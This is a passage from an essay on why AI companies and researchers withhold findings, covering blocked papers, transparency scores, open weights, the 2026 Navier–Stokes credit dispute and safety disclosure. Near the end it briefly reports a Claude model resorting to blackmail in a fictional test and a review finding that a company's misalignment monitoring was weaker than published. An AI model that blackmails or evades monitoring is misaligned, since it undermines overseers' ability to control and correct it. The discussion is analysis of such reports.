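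Google DeepMind also blocked some papers altogether. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that these included papers that revealed sensitive information about its Gemini models or made comparisons in which Gemini looked bad. Managers sometimes also stopped papers on the weaknesses of other companies' systems because they did not want to seem hostile. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* mentions OpenAI's models as an example of such systems.

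A company may withhold results for reasons other than protecting its lead. An unflattering comparison teaches competitors little about building a model, so withholding it mainly protects Google's reputation with customers. A paper on a flaw in OpenAI's model would help OpenAI fix it, but it would also warn the model's users. The public may lose more when a company withholds findings like these than when it withholds a training trick, since competitors have a reason to rediscover the trick.

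One researcher called being unable to publish a "career killer", and some researchers left because of it. Google DeepMind replied that it still shares a lot of research, but acknowledged that its policy had changed. The Financial Times relied on current and former staff, who may have been unusually unhappy with the rules. Their accounts also don't show what share of papers the company delayed or blocked.

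Anthropic and OpenAI also sought a significant say over what independent evaluators publish because they were worried about trade secrets, according to a Reuters report described by Stan (2026) in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*.

### Counting papers

According to a July 2026 preprint, AI companies valued at more than $1 billion together accounted for about one in 1,000 AI papers in 2025, and more than half of these companies had never led a research paper.

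These figures show that most companies contribute little to the scientific literature, but they don't measure how much those companies withhold. A firm that builds a product on someone else's model may have no new method to publish. The count also leaves out blog posts, papers led by others, and system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Universities publish so many AI papers that even a very open group of companies would account for a small share.

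Industry's share of AI papers is much larger if it includes papers that companies only helped to fund. According to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), industry funded less than 2% of AI papers in 2015 and more than 11% in 2020. The share has since fallen by about 14%, which would leave it near 10%. That is a small decline given that several leading companies restricted publication during this period, but one would expect it if they mostly withheld a few valuable papers.

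Published papers have also become more informative. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) analyses 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. The share of experimental papers that documented at least five of the things needed to repeat the work rose from 8% in 2014 to 43% in 2024. This is good news about academic AI research, but companies could still have become more secretive, because the sample excludes papers they blocked from publication.

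Researchers can now also get recognition without a paper. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample, found with the company's Claude Fable 5 model, to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. Hammersley (2026) notes in *Frontier models, transparency and trust; a new golden age in research…for some?* that the announcement was a tweet, not a preprint, and had more than 39 million views by 27 July. If such attention helps a researcher's career, a company can offer it to recruits without letting them publish its training methods.

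### Scoring what companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures what companies reveal about their main AI models, whether in papers or elsewhere. In the 2025 edition, researchers at Stanford and other universities scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company discloses the size of its training data. Two people scored each answer independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then correct mistakes or supply more information, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

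*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. Much of this fall may reflect changes to the index rather than greater secrecy. Fifty-five of the questions were new, only nine were unchanged, and some of the others were stricter. The index also included four companies for the first time, all with low scores. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for nearly half of the drop.

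Companies also cooperated less. In 2024, all 14 companies in the index submitted reports about themselves, often containing new information. In 2025, only seven of the 23 companies contacted did so, and Wan and colleagues searched public documents for the other six they scored. Mistral, which did not submit a report in 2025, saw its score fall from 55 to 18. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 even though it submitted one.

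Better evidence of a decline is that some companies stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it was one of the most open companies overall. Fewer companies than before described the stages of training and their goals.

Companies revealed far more about results than about methods. Twelve of the 13 companies published results from tests of their models' capabilities, but only two released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data, so readers can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorization. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each satisfactorily answered at most three of the 34 questions about the data, computing power and other resources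 used to build a model.

The index weights every question equally. A company earns one point for publishing its terms of use and one for releasing its training code, although the code would be much more useful to a competitor. A high score therefore doesn't mean a company shares its most valuable partial results.

The missing training details noted in Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index fit the same pattern. Industry produced more than 90% of notable AI models in 2025, so these gaps affect most of what outsiders can learn about the field. Reported counts of parameters (weights) have stayed near one trillion for three years, perhaps only because the companies with the biggest models have stopped reporting them. Outsiders can still estimate the computing power used for training, which has continued to rise, so leaving out a figure does not always keep it secret.

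### Open weights and what they leave out

Some companies release their models' weights so that anyone can download, run and modify them. Alibaba and DeepSeek in China have done so with models close to the frontier, and Meta has done so in the United States. DeepSeek also published an account of how it trained its R1 model to reason.

Releasing open weights is most attractive to a company that trails its competitors or earns its money from something other than its models. Suppose the leading company charges $10 for a task that costs it $2 to run. A competitor then releases the weights of a model nearly as good, and anyone with suitable servers can offer the task for $3. If the leader has to cut its price to $5, its profit on the task falls from $8 to $3. The competitor loses little if it had few paying customers for its own model, and it may gain if it sells something people use with the model,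 such as the servers Alibaba rents out.

Chinese developers have a further reason to release weights, because many foreign customers do not want to send their data to China. These customers can run a downloaded model on their own machines. A release can also attract outside programmers, who build tools for the model and find its faults, and it can quickly earn the developer a worldwide reputation. These motives are inferences from the companies' positions, and it is hard to tell how much each one matters. If these inferences are right, a developer that took the lead would have more reason to keep its next model closed.

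A company can also release one model and keep another. Google has released open models called Gemma, and OpenAI has released open models called gpt-oss, but both companies keep their main models closed, much as the company in the earlier example published its less valuable papers.

Open weights do not reveal how a company made the model. The table shows the percentage of questions each company satisfied in six areas of the 2025 Transparency Index.

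| Company and model | Weights | Model information | Data sources | Data size and content | Computing power | Risks | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | Open | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Open | 75 | 17 | 20 | 44 | 20 | 20 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | Open | 75 | 17 | 20 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Open | 75 | 33 | 20 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | Closed | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 80 |
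| OpenAI, o3 | Closed | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 80 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Closed | 0 | 33 | 0 | 11 | 20 | 40 |

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta described their models' architecture, but they had little choice, because people need it to run the weights. They revealed much less about their data. DeepSeek disclosed how long the final training run took and what hardware it used, but not the total computing power used, including for experiments. By contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI scored well for disclosing risks and safeguards but very low for disclosing how they built their models.

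IBM was the only company of the 13 to release code that would let others train its model as well as run it. With weights alone, a competitor can use a model immediately and adapt it to new tasks, but it can't repeat the training or learn which experiments failed and which choices improved the model. A company that releases only weights therefore keeps many of the partial results that led to the model.

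### Explanations for the decline

Commercial rivalry is the best explanation for the growing secrecy about training methods. Google restricted publication soon after a competitor profited from its research, and its 2023 rule tied publication to product development. Anthropic's 2024 policy separated safety research from the findings that would most help competitors. Wan and colleagues also found that companies were least open about computing power for the models thought to have used the most, and suggest that companies see their computing investment as a competitive advantage.

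The time it takes to write papers explains only some of what companies withhold. A small company may reasonably decide that its engineers have more urgent work, which could be why many startups valued at over $1 billion have never led a paper. But time doesn't explain why companies withhold a model's parameter count, which takes one line to report, or why Google DeepMind delayed papers its researchers had already written.

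Slow peer review is also a poor explanation for leaving out training details, because it affects where companies publish rather than what they include. A journal or conference may take months to accept a paper, by which time the model it describes may be out of date. This gives companies a good reason to publish preprints or blog posts instead, and many do.

Security is a more serious argument for secrecy. If a method would help someone build a dangerous system, a company may be right to keep it secret even if it has no competitors. Sutskever objected to openness on these grounds. However, the security argument is hard to separate from self-interest, because the methods that make a model more dangerous often also make it more profitable. It also doesn't justify every omission. Google's reluctance to publish unflattering comparisons had nothing to do with security, and a company can usually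 disclose its carbon emissions without helping an attacker. Even some security information is safe to share in general terms, since eight of the 13 companies described how they protect their weights from theft.

Legal risk probably discourages disclosure most when it comes to training data. Authors and publishers have sued several AI companies for using their work without permission, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one of these cases. A company that lists its sources may be giving the next claimant evidence. Wan and colleagues suggest that liability also discourages companies from reporting risks, since a customer who is harmed could use the report in court. This would help explain why companies publish more about capabilities than about risks.

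Neither the law nor competition makes secrecy unavoidable, however. IBM disclosed where it got its data, including licensed data, and that its model cost about $10 million to build. It could be open partly because it was not competing to build the most capable model. IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer, the three companies with the highest scores, all sell mainly to other businesses, which may want to know what they are buying.

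## Unpublished mathematics and AI systems that can finish it

AI companies that keep their own partial results secret can also finish other people's. In September 2026, OpenAI solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics within a week of hearing a rumour that somebody else had done so. The rumour was wrong, as two mathematicians had solved only an easier version, and had not yet published it because they wanted to write it up properly.

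### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow could blow up, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. Mathematicians widely regard a blow-up in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, as a step towards the full problem, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

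Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, did much of the groundwork. By 2023 they had proved that a version of the Euler equations blows up when an outside force acts on the fluid, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. They built the flow from infinitely many layers. The force on each layer was smooth, but the combined force was not, and the prize problem requires a smooth force.

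Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, set out to make the force smooth. He worked with Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who announced the Jacobian counterexample, and they used AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The table combines their account with OpenAI's.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain a blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth force |
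| 22 August | They verify the proof in Lean, a programming language for checking proofs, and start rewriting it for readers |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a new internal model |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears that somebody has solved two Millennium problems, and sets its model to work on all the open ones |
| 3 September | Buckmaster tells a mathematician at OpenAI that the pair will post their work shortly; the reply asks for details, to avoid competing |
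| 5 September | OpenAI's system finds a Navier–Stokes proof after about 88 hours |
| 6 September | OpenAI finishes checking the proof in Lean and discusses a joint announcement with Buckmaster, who declines its offers |
| 7 September | Buckmaster and Alpöge post their results just before midnight in New York |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes its proof about 12 hours later |

The pair had checked their Euler proof by 22 August but withheld it for 16 days, mainly because of the quality of the writing. Buckmaster called the first AI-generated proof "the most horrendous I have ever read" and wanted mathematicians to see a readable argument first. The delay also protected their lead on the Navier–Stokes problem, which they hoped to reach by the same route.

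When they did publish, Buckmaster apologised that the Euler paper was "AI slop". They withheld another result, on an easier version of Navier–Stokes, because they had not finished verifying it.

*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI staff gave groups of AI agents every official version of the problem, along with some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations and found a blow-up with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and used Codex, its coding tool, to pass the most useful findings between groups. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, put the computing cost at several million dollars.

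Both sides agree that a rumour started OpenAI's effort. OpenAI says it later realised the rumour concerned Buckmaster and Alpöge, and it recognises their priority on the Euler problem with a force. It says neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before its release.

Buckmaster suspected otherwise because OpenAI's proof used a smooth force, an approach almost nobody else was trying. This is weak evidence, because two of the four official versions of the problem allow a smooth force and OpenAI says it tried all four. Its agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's ideas were already public. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's, but OpenAI says the proofs differ significantly. Even a close resemblance could come from the earlier work that both relied on.

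The two sides also disagree about how much people contributed. In his first message to Alpöge, Bubeck said the model had needed "very little human input". Buckmaster says he later learned that a whole team had worked on it. OpenAI's published account describes people choosing problems and redirecting agents, but Bubeck says nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics. The team may have directed the search without supplying the mathematics.

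The private conversations are harder to judge, because nobody independent has tested the two sides' accounts. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Buckmaster says Bubeck twice asked to have Alpöge removed as an author. Bubeck denies asking to remove Alpöge from the pair's own work. He says he was discussing a rewrite of OpenAI's proof, with Buckmaster as lead author, and thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to write up OpenAI's result. He also says the pair admitted using internal Anthropic models, whereas Buckmaster describes their work as a personal collaboration without their employers' involvement. Bubeck has apologised for asking Buckmaster why he would ruin his career by going public, a remark Buckmaster took as a threat.

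### How a fast finisher changes the choice

A lead is worth very little against a rival that can finish the problem in days. In the earlier race between Ana and Ben, the first step is twice as easy as the second, and the second is worth 100. If the two are equally able, Ana does better by publishing the first step when it is worth more than 25. If Ben is 99 times as able as Ana, that threshold falls to 0.5. In that case, she should immediately publish almost anything that earns credit.

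This assumes that Ben is already working on the problem. An AI company could work on thousands of problems, and may ignore Ana's until something draws its attention. Suppose the first step is worth 20 and publishing it would lead the company to finish the second within days. Ana gets 20 if she publishes, and 120 if she stays silent and completes both steps. Even if silence gives her only a one-in-five chance of finishing undisturbed, and nothing otherwise, it is worth 24 on average, which is more than she gets by publishing. A fast rival can therefore make her publish sooner if it would find the problem without her, or hide her work completely if it wouldn't.

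Research directions are even more likely to stay hidden because they earn no credit by themselves. Suppose Ana has an idea for solving a problem worth 100 and expects to succeed if nobody else tries. Her colleagues' comments would be worth 15 to her, but there is a one-in-five chance that somebody who hears the idea will pursue it. If that person is about as fast as Ana, she loses half the reward. Her expected loss is then 10, which is less than the comments are worth, so she should share the idea. But if the person has an AI system that finishes in days, Ana loses nearly all the reward, and her expected loss of about 20 is a reason to keep the idea to herself.

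The Navier–Stokes case partly fits both predictions. Buckmaster and Alpöge kept their approach to the prize problem private, then hurried to release the steps that could earn credit when they learned that OpenAI was competing. They kept priority on the Euler result partly because OpenAI let them. OpenAI had a checked Navier–Stokes proof and its own Euler result by 6 September, and could have published both before they were ready.

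Secrecy also had a disadvantage in this case that the arithmetic does not include. OpenAI was pursuing a rumoured solution to a Millennium problem, but the pair had not solved one. If they had posted the Euler proof on 22 August, they would have had clear priority, and OpenAI might have had less reason to believe the rumour. But OpenAI might equally have used their paper as a starting point. Nobody can tell which, because OpenAI's new model was also improving quickly and the company wanted to test it.

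### Tao's warning about open science

On 8 September, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) wrote that the incentives may now favour keeping promising research directions secret. He argued that even a rumour that somebody is working on a problem can trigger a massive AI effort to solve it before the original project reaches its full potential. If researchers stopped sharing directions in response, they would reverse "centuries of traditions of open science".

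Tao (2026) considers good problems scarcer than solutions. Anyone can invent an unsolved problem, such as finding an extremely distant digit of pi, but solving most of them would teach mathematicians nothing. Tao compares this to running short of drinking water while surrounded by ocean. A useful problem has to be hard enough to require a new idea but easy enough for somebody to solve. AI has made many problems too easy to be useful in this way, but nobody outside the AI companies knows which ones are still hard.

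This is partly because the companies don't disclose their negative results. If OpenAI's system failed on a problem after a week, a professor would like to know before assigning that problem to a doctoral student. The company has little to gain from announcing the failure, and the announcement might embarrass it or show a competitor where its model is weak.

Tao's reasoning agrees with the sharing models, but so far it is a prediction based on very few cases. No survey has yet measured whether mathematicians have become more secretive since September. They may have more openness to lose than other academics, since they were the most likely to disclose findings before publication in the survey by Thursby and colleagues. Some were already careful about whom they told. András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that he always thinks twice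 before discussing ideas with others, because dishonest colleagues sometimes take them.

There is some evidence that AI systems can now easily solve published problems. Dave Anderson, a professor at Ohio State University, tested publicly available models on three problems from a list compiled by specialists in algebraic combinatorics. *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra struggled with the first but produced solutions to the other two in a couple of hours. Anderson supplied no mathematics, only a description of the task and repeated encouragement to keep going.

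Anderson had not checked the solutions carefully or verified them in Lean, and he had begun by asking Claude which problems looked most suitable, so the success rate is weak evidence about the list as a whole. But he thought the resulting papers were good enough that he might have advised a journal to send them to referees. Anyone with a subscription could do the same, whereas the Navier–Stokes effort cost millions of dollars. A mathematician who adds a problem to such a list can no longer expect it to occupy students for years, which is good if the aim is to get the answer but a drawback if the aim is to train students.

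### The medallists' declaration and the October manuscripts

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a joint declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). The signatories included Tao, who posted the text, and James Maynard, who had worked on the Polymath prime-gaps project. They argue that AI companies treat famous problems as tests of their models, while mathematicians solve them mainly to gain understanding. They say companies that rush to announce solutions leave no time to isolate the new ideas or credit earlier work. They want mathematicians, companies and society to address this urgently, but they don't propose a particular rule.

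*Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) reports that more than 7,000 people had signed the statement by 18 September. In one response, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that the objections "will not age well". Mathematicians already accept some human proofs that run to thousands of pages and that no individual can fully absorb. Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs in the same way.

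On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). In *New Math from OpenAI*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. A company that can attempt this many problems can reach one that somebody is working on without hearing a rumour about it, so the case for publishing partial results quickly is stronger than it was in August for problems already on public lists. A new problem that nobody has written down is still safe until somebody mentions it.

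Critics mainly objected to the manuscripts' quality and to how they credited other people. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, calls the release a watershed and praises "some tremendous ideas", but finds the papers atrociously written and says they break mathematicians' rules of attribution. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, adds that OpenAI split 372 results across 719 files. Anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain which steps are new, and a journal would normally send papers like these back for revision.

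On 26 October, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of another Millennium problem. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November, but Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) similarly complained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof builds on.

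Researchers publish a step early because they benefit from doing so, and how much they benefit depends on whether the people who use the step cite them. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa received generous credit. Buckmaster credited them with the basic idea and said that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal. If AI-written papers regularly leave out the people whose steps they build on, researchers will benefit less from publishing a step, at a time when it has also become harder to benefit from withholding one.

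Juhász argues that the public gains more from faster discovery than mathematicians lose. He writes that nobody would accept cancer researchers refusing a cure that AI could find in weeks so that they could have the experience of finding it themselves. Readable AI proofs also give mathematicians new techniques to study, and a solved problem usually leads to deeper questions. Juhász treats OpenAI's alleged failures to give credit and keep confidences as a separate issue from competition, and does not excuse them. On this view, a company may try to solve a problem it hears others are working on, but may not use ideas they gave it in confidence or leave out their names.

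This is a convincing argument against banning AI from mathematics or reserving certain problems for people. It is a weaker answer to Tao, who fears that researchers will stop publishing their best directions, because the public would then lose knowledge too, including directions that an AI system could have used. Which effect is larger depends on whether AI systems learn to find good problems themselves. Human secrecy will matter little if they do, but if they continue to depend on people for directions, the companies have their own reason to protect those who supply them.

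### Unpublished work in a company's AI tools

Researchers may reveal their ideas to a company just by using its model. Buckmaster says that he and Alpöge put all their drafts into OpenAI's Codex throughout the project. He says he asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on those sessions and got no answer. OpenAI later said that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It thinks it unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but says it "cannot rule out" the possibility.

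A model could benefit from a draft even if no employee ever read it. De-identification removes details such as names, which protects a person's privacy but does little to keep a mathematician's argument secret. The pair made their main advance on 15 August, almost two weeks before OpenAI started training the new model, but this doesn't show that their sessions were in its training data. TNW lists information that would help settle this: which products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on data from them, and the agents' logs. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, says that nobody looked at the pair's prompts and that the model had no live access to the web.

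The protection depends partly on the type of account. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, OpenAI says that it does not train on what its business customers enter by default, and that people with personal ChatGPT accounts can opt out. A university group may have members on both kinds of account, so one person's settings can expose everyone's work.

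Biologists raised a similar concern about Anthropic that month. Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for gene editing. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the team there had shared with Claude. According to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

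Anthropic's answer was firmer than OpenAI's. According to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), the company said that it did not train Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team cannot access them. If both statements are correct, Claude could not have learned of the finding from the researchers' conversations with it. Independent discovery is quite possible, as in the protein races Hill and Stein studied. But outsiders can't verify what a company did with its transcripts, so a similar result will arouse suspicion even when the company has done nothing wrong.

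Few researchers will give up AI models to protect their ideas. Suppose Ana has a 30% chance of solving her problem first without an AI model and a 60% chance with one. She should use the model unless there is more than a 50% chance that it will leak her idea and someone else will get the result first. Running an open-weight model on her own computer would be safer, because her drafts would never go to a company. That model would be less capable, though, and she still couldn't use the best models that companies keep for themselves.

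Access to those models may also lead researchers to share their ideas with only one company. OpenAI offered Buckmaster computing power when he wrote on 3 September, and Bubeck says he wanted to offer the pair access to its internal model so that they could try to solve Navier–Stokes themselves. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that on 20 November Alpöge used internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. A mathematician with a good direction may reasonably prefer such a partnership to publishing the idea. The answer would probably come quickly, but other mathematicians wouldn't see the direction or the failed attempts.

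### Proposed remedies

Several mathematicians want to reward something other than being first with a proof. Tao (2026) proposed on 5 September that AI companies compete to announce new mathematical insights instead of solutions. His idea of "analysis-required" problems, which would require an analysis as well as a solution, has a similar purpose. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, wants universities to give a new and compelling "motivated explanation" as much academic credit as they have given to proofs of open problems.

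Credit for explanations could make it safer to share a research direction. In the earlier example, Ana should hide her idea because she expects to lose 20 by sharing it and gain only 15. If she could still earn 40 of the 100 by explaining an AI system's proof, her expected loss would fall to 12 and she should share the idea. This works only while people explain proofs better than AI does. Juhász expects that AI may soon be good at building theories too, and it could become good at explaining proofs as well. Insight is also harder to judge than a proof, which a computer can check, so companies competing on insights might argue over who had won.

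Calegari thinks mathematicians should concentrate on what they control, which is how they hire, publish and train students. Buckmaster (2026), in *Mathematics is a subject for the young*, considers it a duty to protect the ideas of graduate students and recent PhDs and recognise their contributions. These mathematicians have the most to lose if a company finishes their work, because they need the credit to get a job. A hiring committee could, for example, give full weight to a partial result that a candidate posted before an AI system solved the problem. This would increase the reward for partial results without requiring anything from the companies.

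Mathematicians had already asked companies to be more open before the dispute. At a workshop in Leiden, they drew up a declaration on AI and mathematics. Jim Portegies, a participant, told Scientific American that technology companies often keep important details private. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof system had solved three hard competition problems, but took more than a year to publish the methods in a peer-reviewed journal. Companies can use mathematicians' steps as soon as they are published, even when the companies have not yet explained how their own systems work.

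In the Navier–Stokes case, OpenAI does not intend to claim the $1 million prize, and it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge its prompts. Sam Altman defended the team's conduct and said they had been curious whether their model could do what Anthropic's had reportedly done. In its statement of 8 September, OpenAI did not promise to leave a problem alone when somebody else is close to solving it, or to contact them before starting. A company has little reason to make such a promise alone, because a competitor that heard the same rumour could still go ahead.

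## Safety findings: voluntary disclosure, silence and reporting duties

Companies have a reason to share safety findings that doesn't apply to most other results, because silence about a dangerous AI model can harm people who aren't competing to build one. When two groups race to prove a theorem, by contrast, silence about a partial result mostly affects who gets the credit. But a safety finding can also embarrass the company that makes it, which is an extra reason to stay silent.

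Who gains from disclosure, and who pays for it, depends on what the company has found.

| Finding | Who gains if the company discloses it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| A method that makes models safer | Everyone affected by models that adopt it, including competitors' customers | The company, which loses a selling point and perhaps a technical lead |
| Evidence that a model is dangerous or misbehaves | Users, regulators and any developer whose models have the same fault | The company, through lost sales, lawsuits and stricter rules |
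| A result that could help attackers | Defenders, if they hear of it first | People whose systems nobody has fixed yet |

Suppose five companies each have a 1% chance a year of an accident that would cost the world $100 billion, and one of them finds a method that halves the risk. If it shares the method with the other four, the expected number of accidents falls by 0.02 a year, which is worth $2 billion to the world. But if a competitor's accident would cost the company itself only $1 billion in lost customers and stricter regulation, sharing is worth $20 million to it. If customers will pay $50 million more for the only model with this protection, the company makes more money by keeping the method to itself. A payment of a little over $30 million would make sharing more profitable.

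Evidence that a model misbehaves is even harder to publish, because every developer with a similar model can learn from it but only the company that publishes it gets the bad press. In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which a Claude model resorted to blackmail in a fictional scenario. Some observers thought the press was punishing the company for publishing such tests when its competitors had not.

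### Openness about safety and openness about capabilities

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Bostrom considers openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good" as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. Developers can fool themselves about a model's safety more easily than about its abilities, because they get clearer feedback on abilities. Outside criticism should therefore help safety research more than other research. Safety also benefits everyone, so independent researchers and their funders may be more willing than a company to do the work and pay for it.

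Bostrom is less sure about openness on capabilities. Knowing what AI can do, and what its developers expect next, helps governments and the public prepare, but it may also intensify the race. Publishing algorithms and code lets competitors catch up with the leader. If a nearly finished system then needed six more months of safety work, the leader might have to skip the work or lose its lead.

This distinction is hard to apply because some safety methods also improve products. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Researchers intended the method to make models do what people want, but it also turned language models into chatbots that people would pay for. Methods for supervising models on work too difficult for people to check can also serve both purposes, since a company that can grade such work reliably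 can train its models to do it better. A company could therefore describe any of this work as safety research when recruiting but treat it as capabilities research when deciding what to publish.

Evidence of danger can also be valuable to competitors. One example is how much AI speeds up a company's own research, which is an important safety question because a sudden acceleration would leave less time to test each model.

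Bostrom expected safety work to be fairly open whatever companies did with the rest. The evidence only partly supports this.

### Evidence that companies withhold safety research

A few staff accounts from 2025 suggest that companies keep some safety work internal. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote that much of the company's safety work was unpublished. A former policy researcher there said that publishing required a growing number of approvals, and that it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. Another former employee recalled that one OpenAI safety team, which no longer exists, had mostly been free to publish. A senior researcher at Anthropic described considerable freedom to publish, limited mainly by the time it takes. These people may not be typical, and nobody has checked their accounts against a list of the work each company finished but did not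 publish.

Companies publish a good deal about safety. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) classified 9,439 generative AI papers that five large companies and six US universities produced between January 2020 and March 2025. About 15% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities' were about safety and reliability.

The companies' safety papers mostly concerned training and testing before release. Only 4% dealt with high-stakes uses and harms such as medical advice, persuasion and misinformation, compared with 6% at the universities. Strauss and colleagues suggest that companies have financial reasons to play down problems that arise once customers are using a model, and only the companies have full records of those problems. However, the difference between 4% and 6% is small, and some companies may have published little on these harms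 because they had not studied them.

Research on autonomous vehicle makers provides better evidence about motives, though it comes from another industry. For *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve people who worked with crash and near-crash records. All thought sharing the data would be useful, and one pointed out that many companies' test cars were collecting the same data over and over in the San Francisco Bay Area. Yet none of the interviewees reported using another organisation's crash data to design a vehicle, and most were unwilling to make their own public.

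The interviewees worried most about what a competitor could learn from the records. A crash dataset can reveal which situations a company considers dangerous, how it builds its models and where they still fail. One engineer's team, for example, had learned to search for a person lying on the ground as a sign that a vehicle had hit a cyclist. Finding such cases is expensive, and one company employed 600 to 700 people in the United States to label data. The interviewees thought privacy and technical difficulties could be solved, and Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that privacy may sometimes be an excuse for not sharing data.

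The study's sample was small, Western and recruited through personal contacts. People willing to be interviewed were probably more open than their colleagues, so the study may understate the secrecy. Its findings plausibly apply to frontier AI, because a good test for deception also takes a lot of work to build and reveals where a company's models fail. But a car maker that keeps crash data private usually doesn't endanger a competitor's customers on the scale that some AI researchers fear from AI.

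More direct evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. In October 2026, it reviewed the internal version of a risk report that Anthropic had published with redactions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of models causing a catastrophe by pursuing their own aims had been low in July. They thought so mainly because the models were not capable enough. But examples missing from the public version led them to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

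A reader of the public report would therefore have been too optimistic about an important safeguard. The review is stronger evidence than the staff accounts, the paper counts or the interviews, because the reviewers saw what the company had left out. But it covers only one report and doesn't show why Anthropic withheld the examples. Some of them might have helped a person or a model evade the monitoring. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut any part of it, but did neither.

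Much safety work goes unpublished for innocent reasons. A paper that takes two researchers a month uses two months of research time, which a team may prefer to spend on the next problem. Many results are small, inconclusive or specific to a model that the company will soon replace. Staff may also fear that a hasty warning will mislead people. These reasons probably explain most of what stays internal, but they don't explain a rule that makes problems harder to publish than solutions.

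A survey of how companies respond when outside safety researchers ask for rough notes could help show why companies don't disclose some findings. They would readily send the notes if lack of time were the main obstacle to disclosure, but would refuse if the obstacle were rivalry or embarrassment. Surveys in genetics have counted requests for data and materials, but nobody seems to have counted requests for safety notes.

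### Damaging findings that companies published

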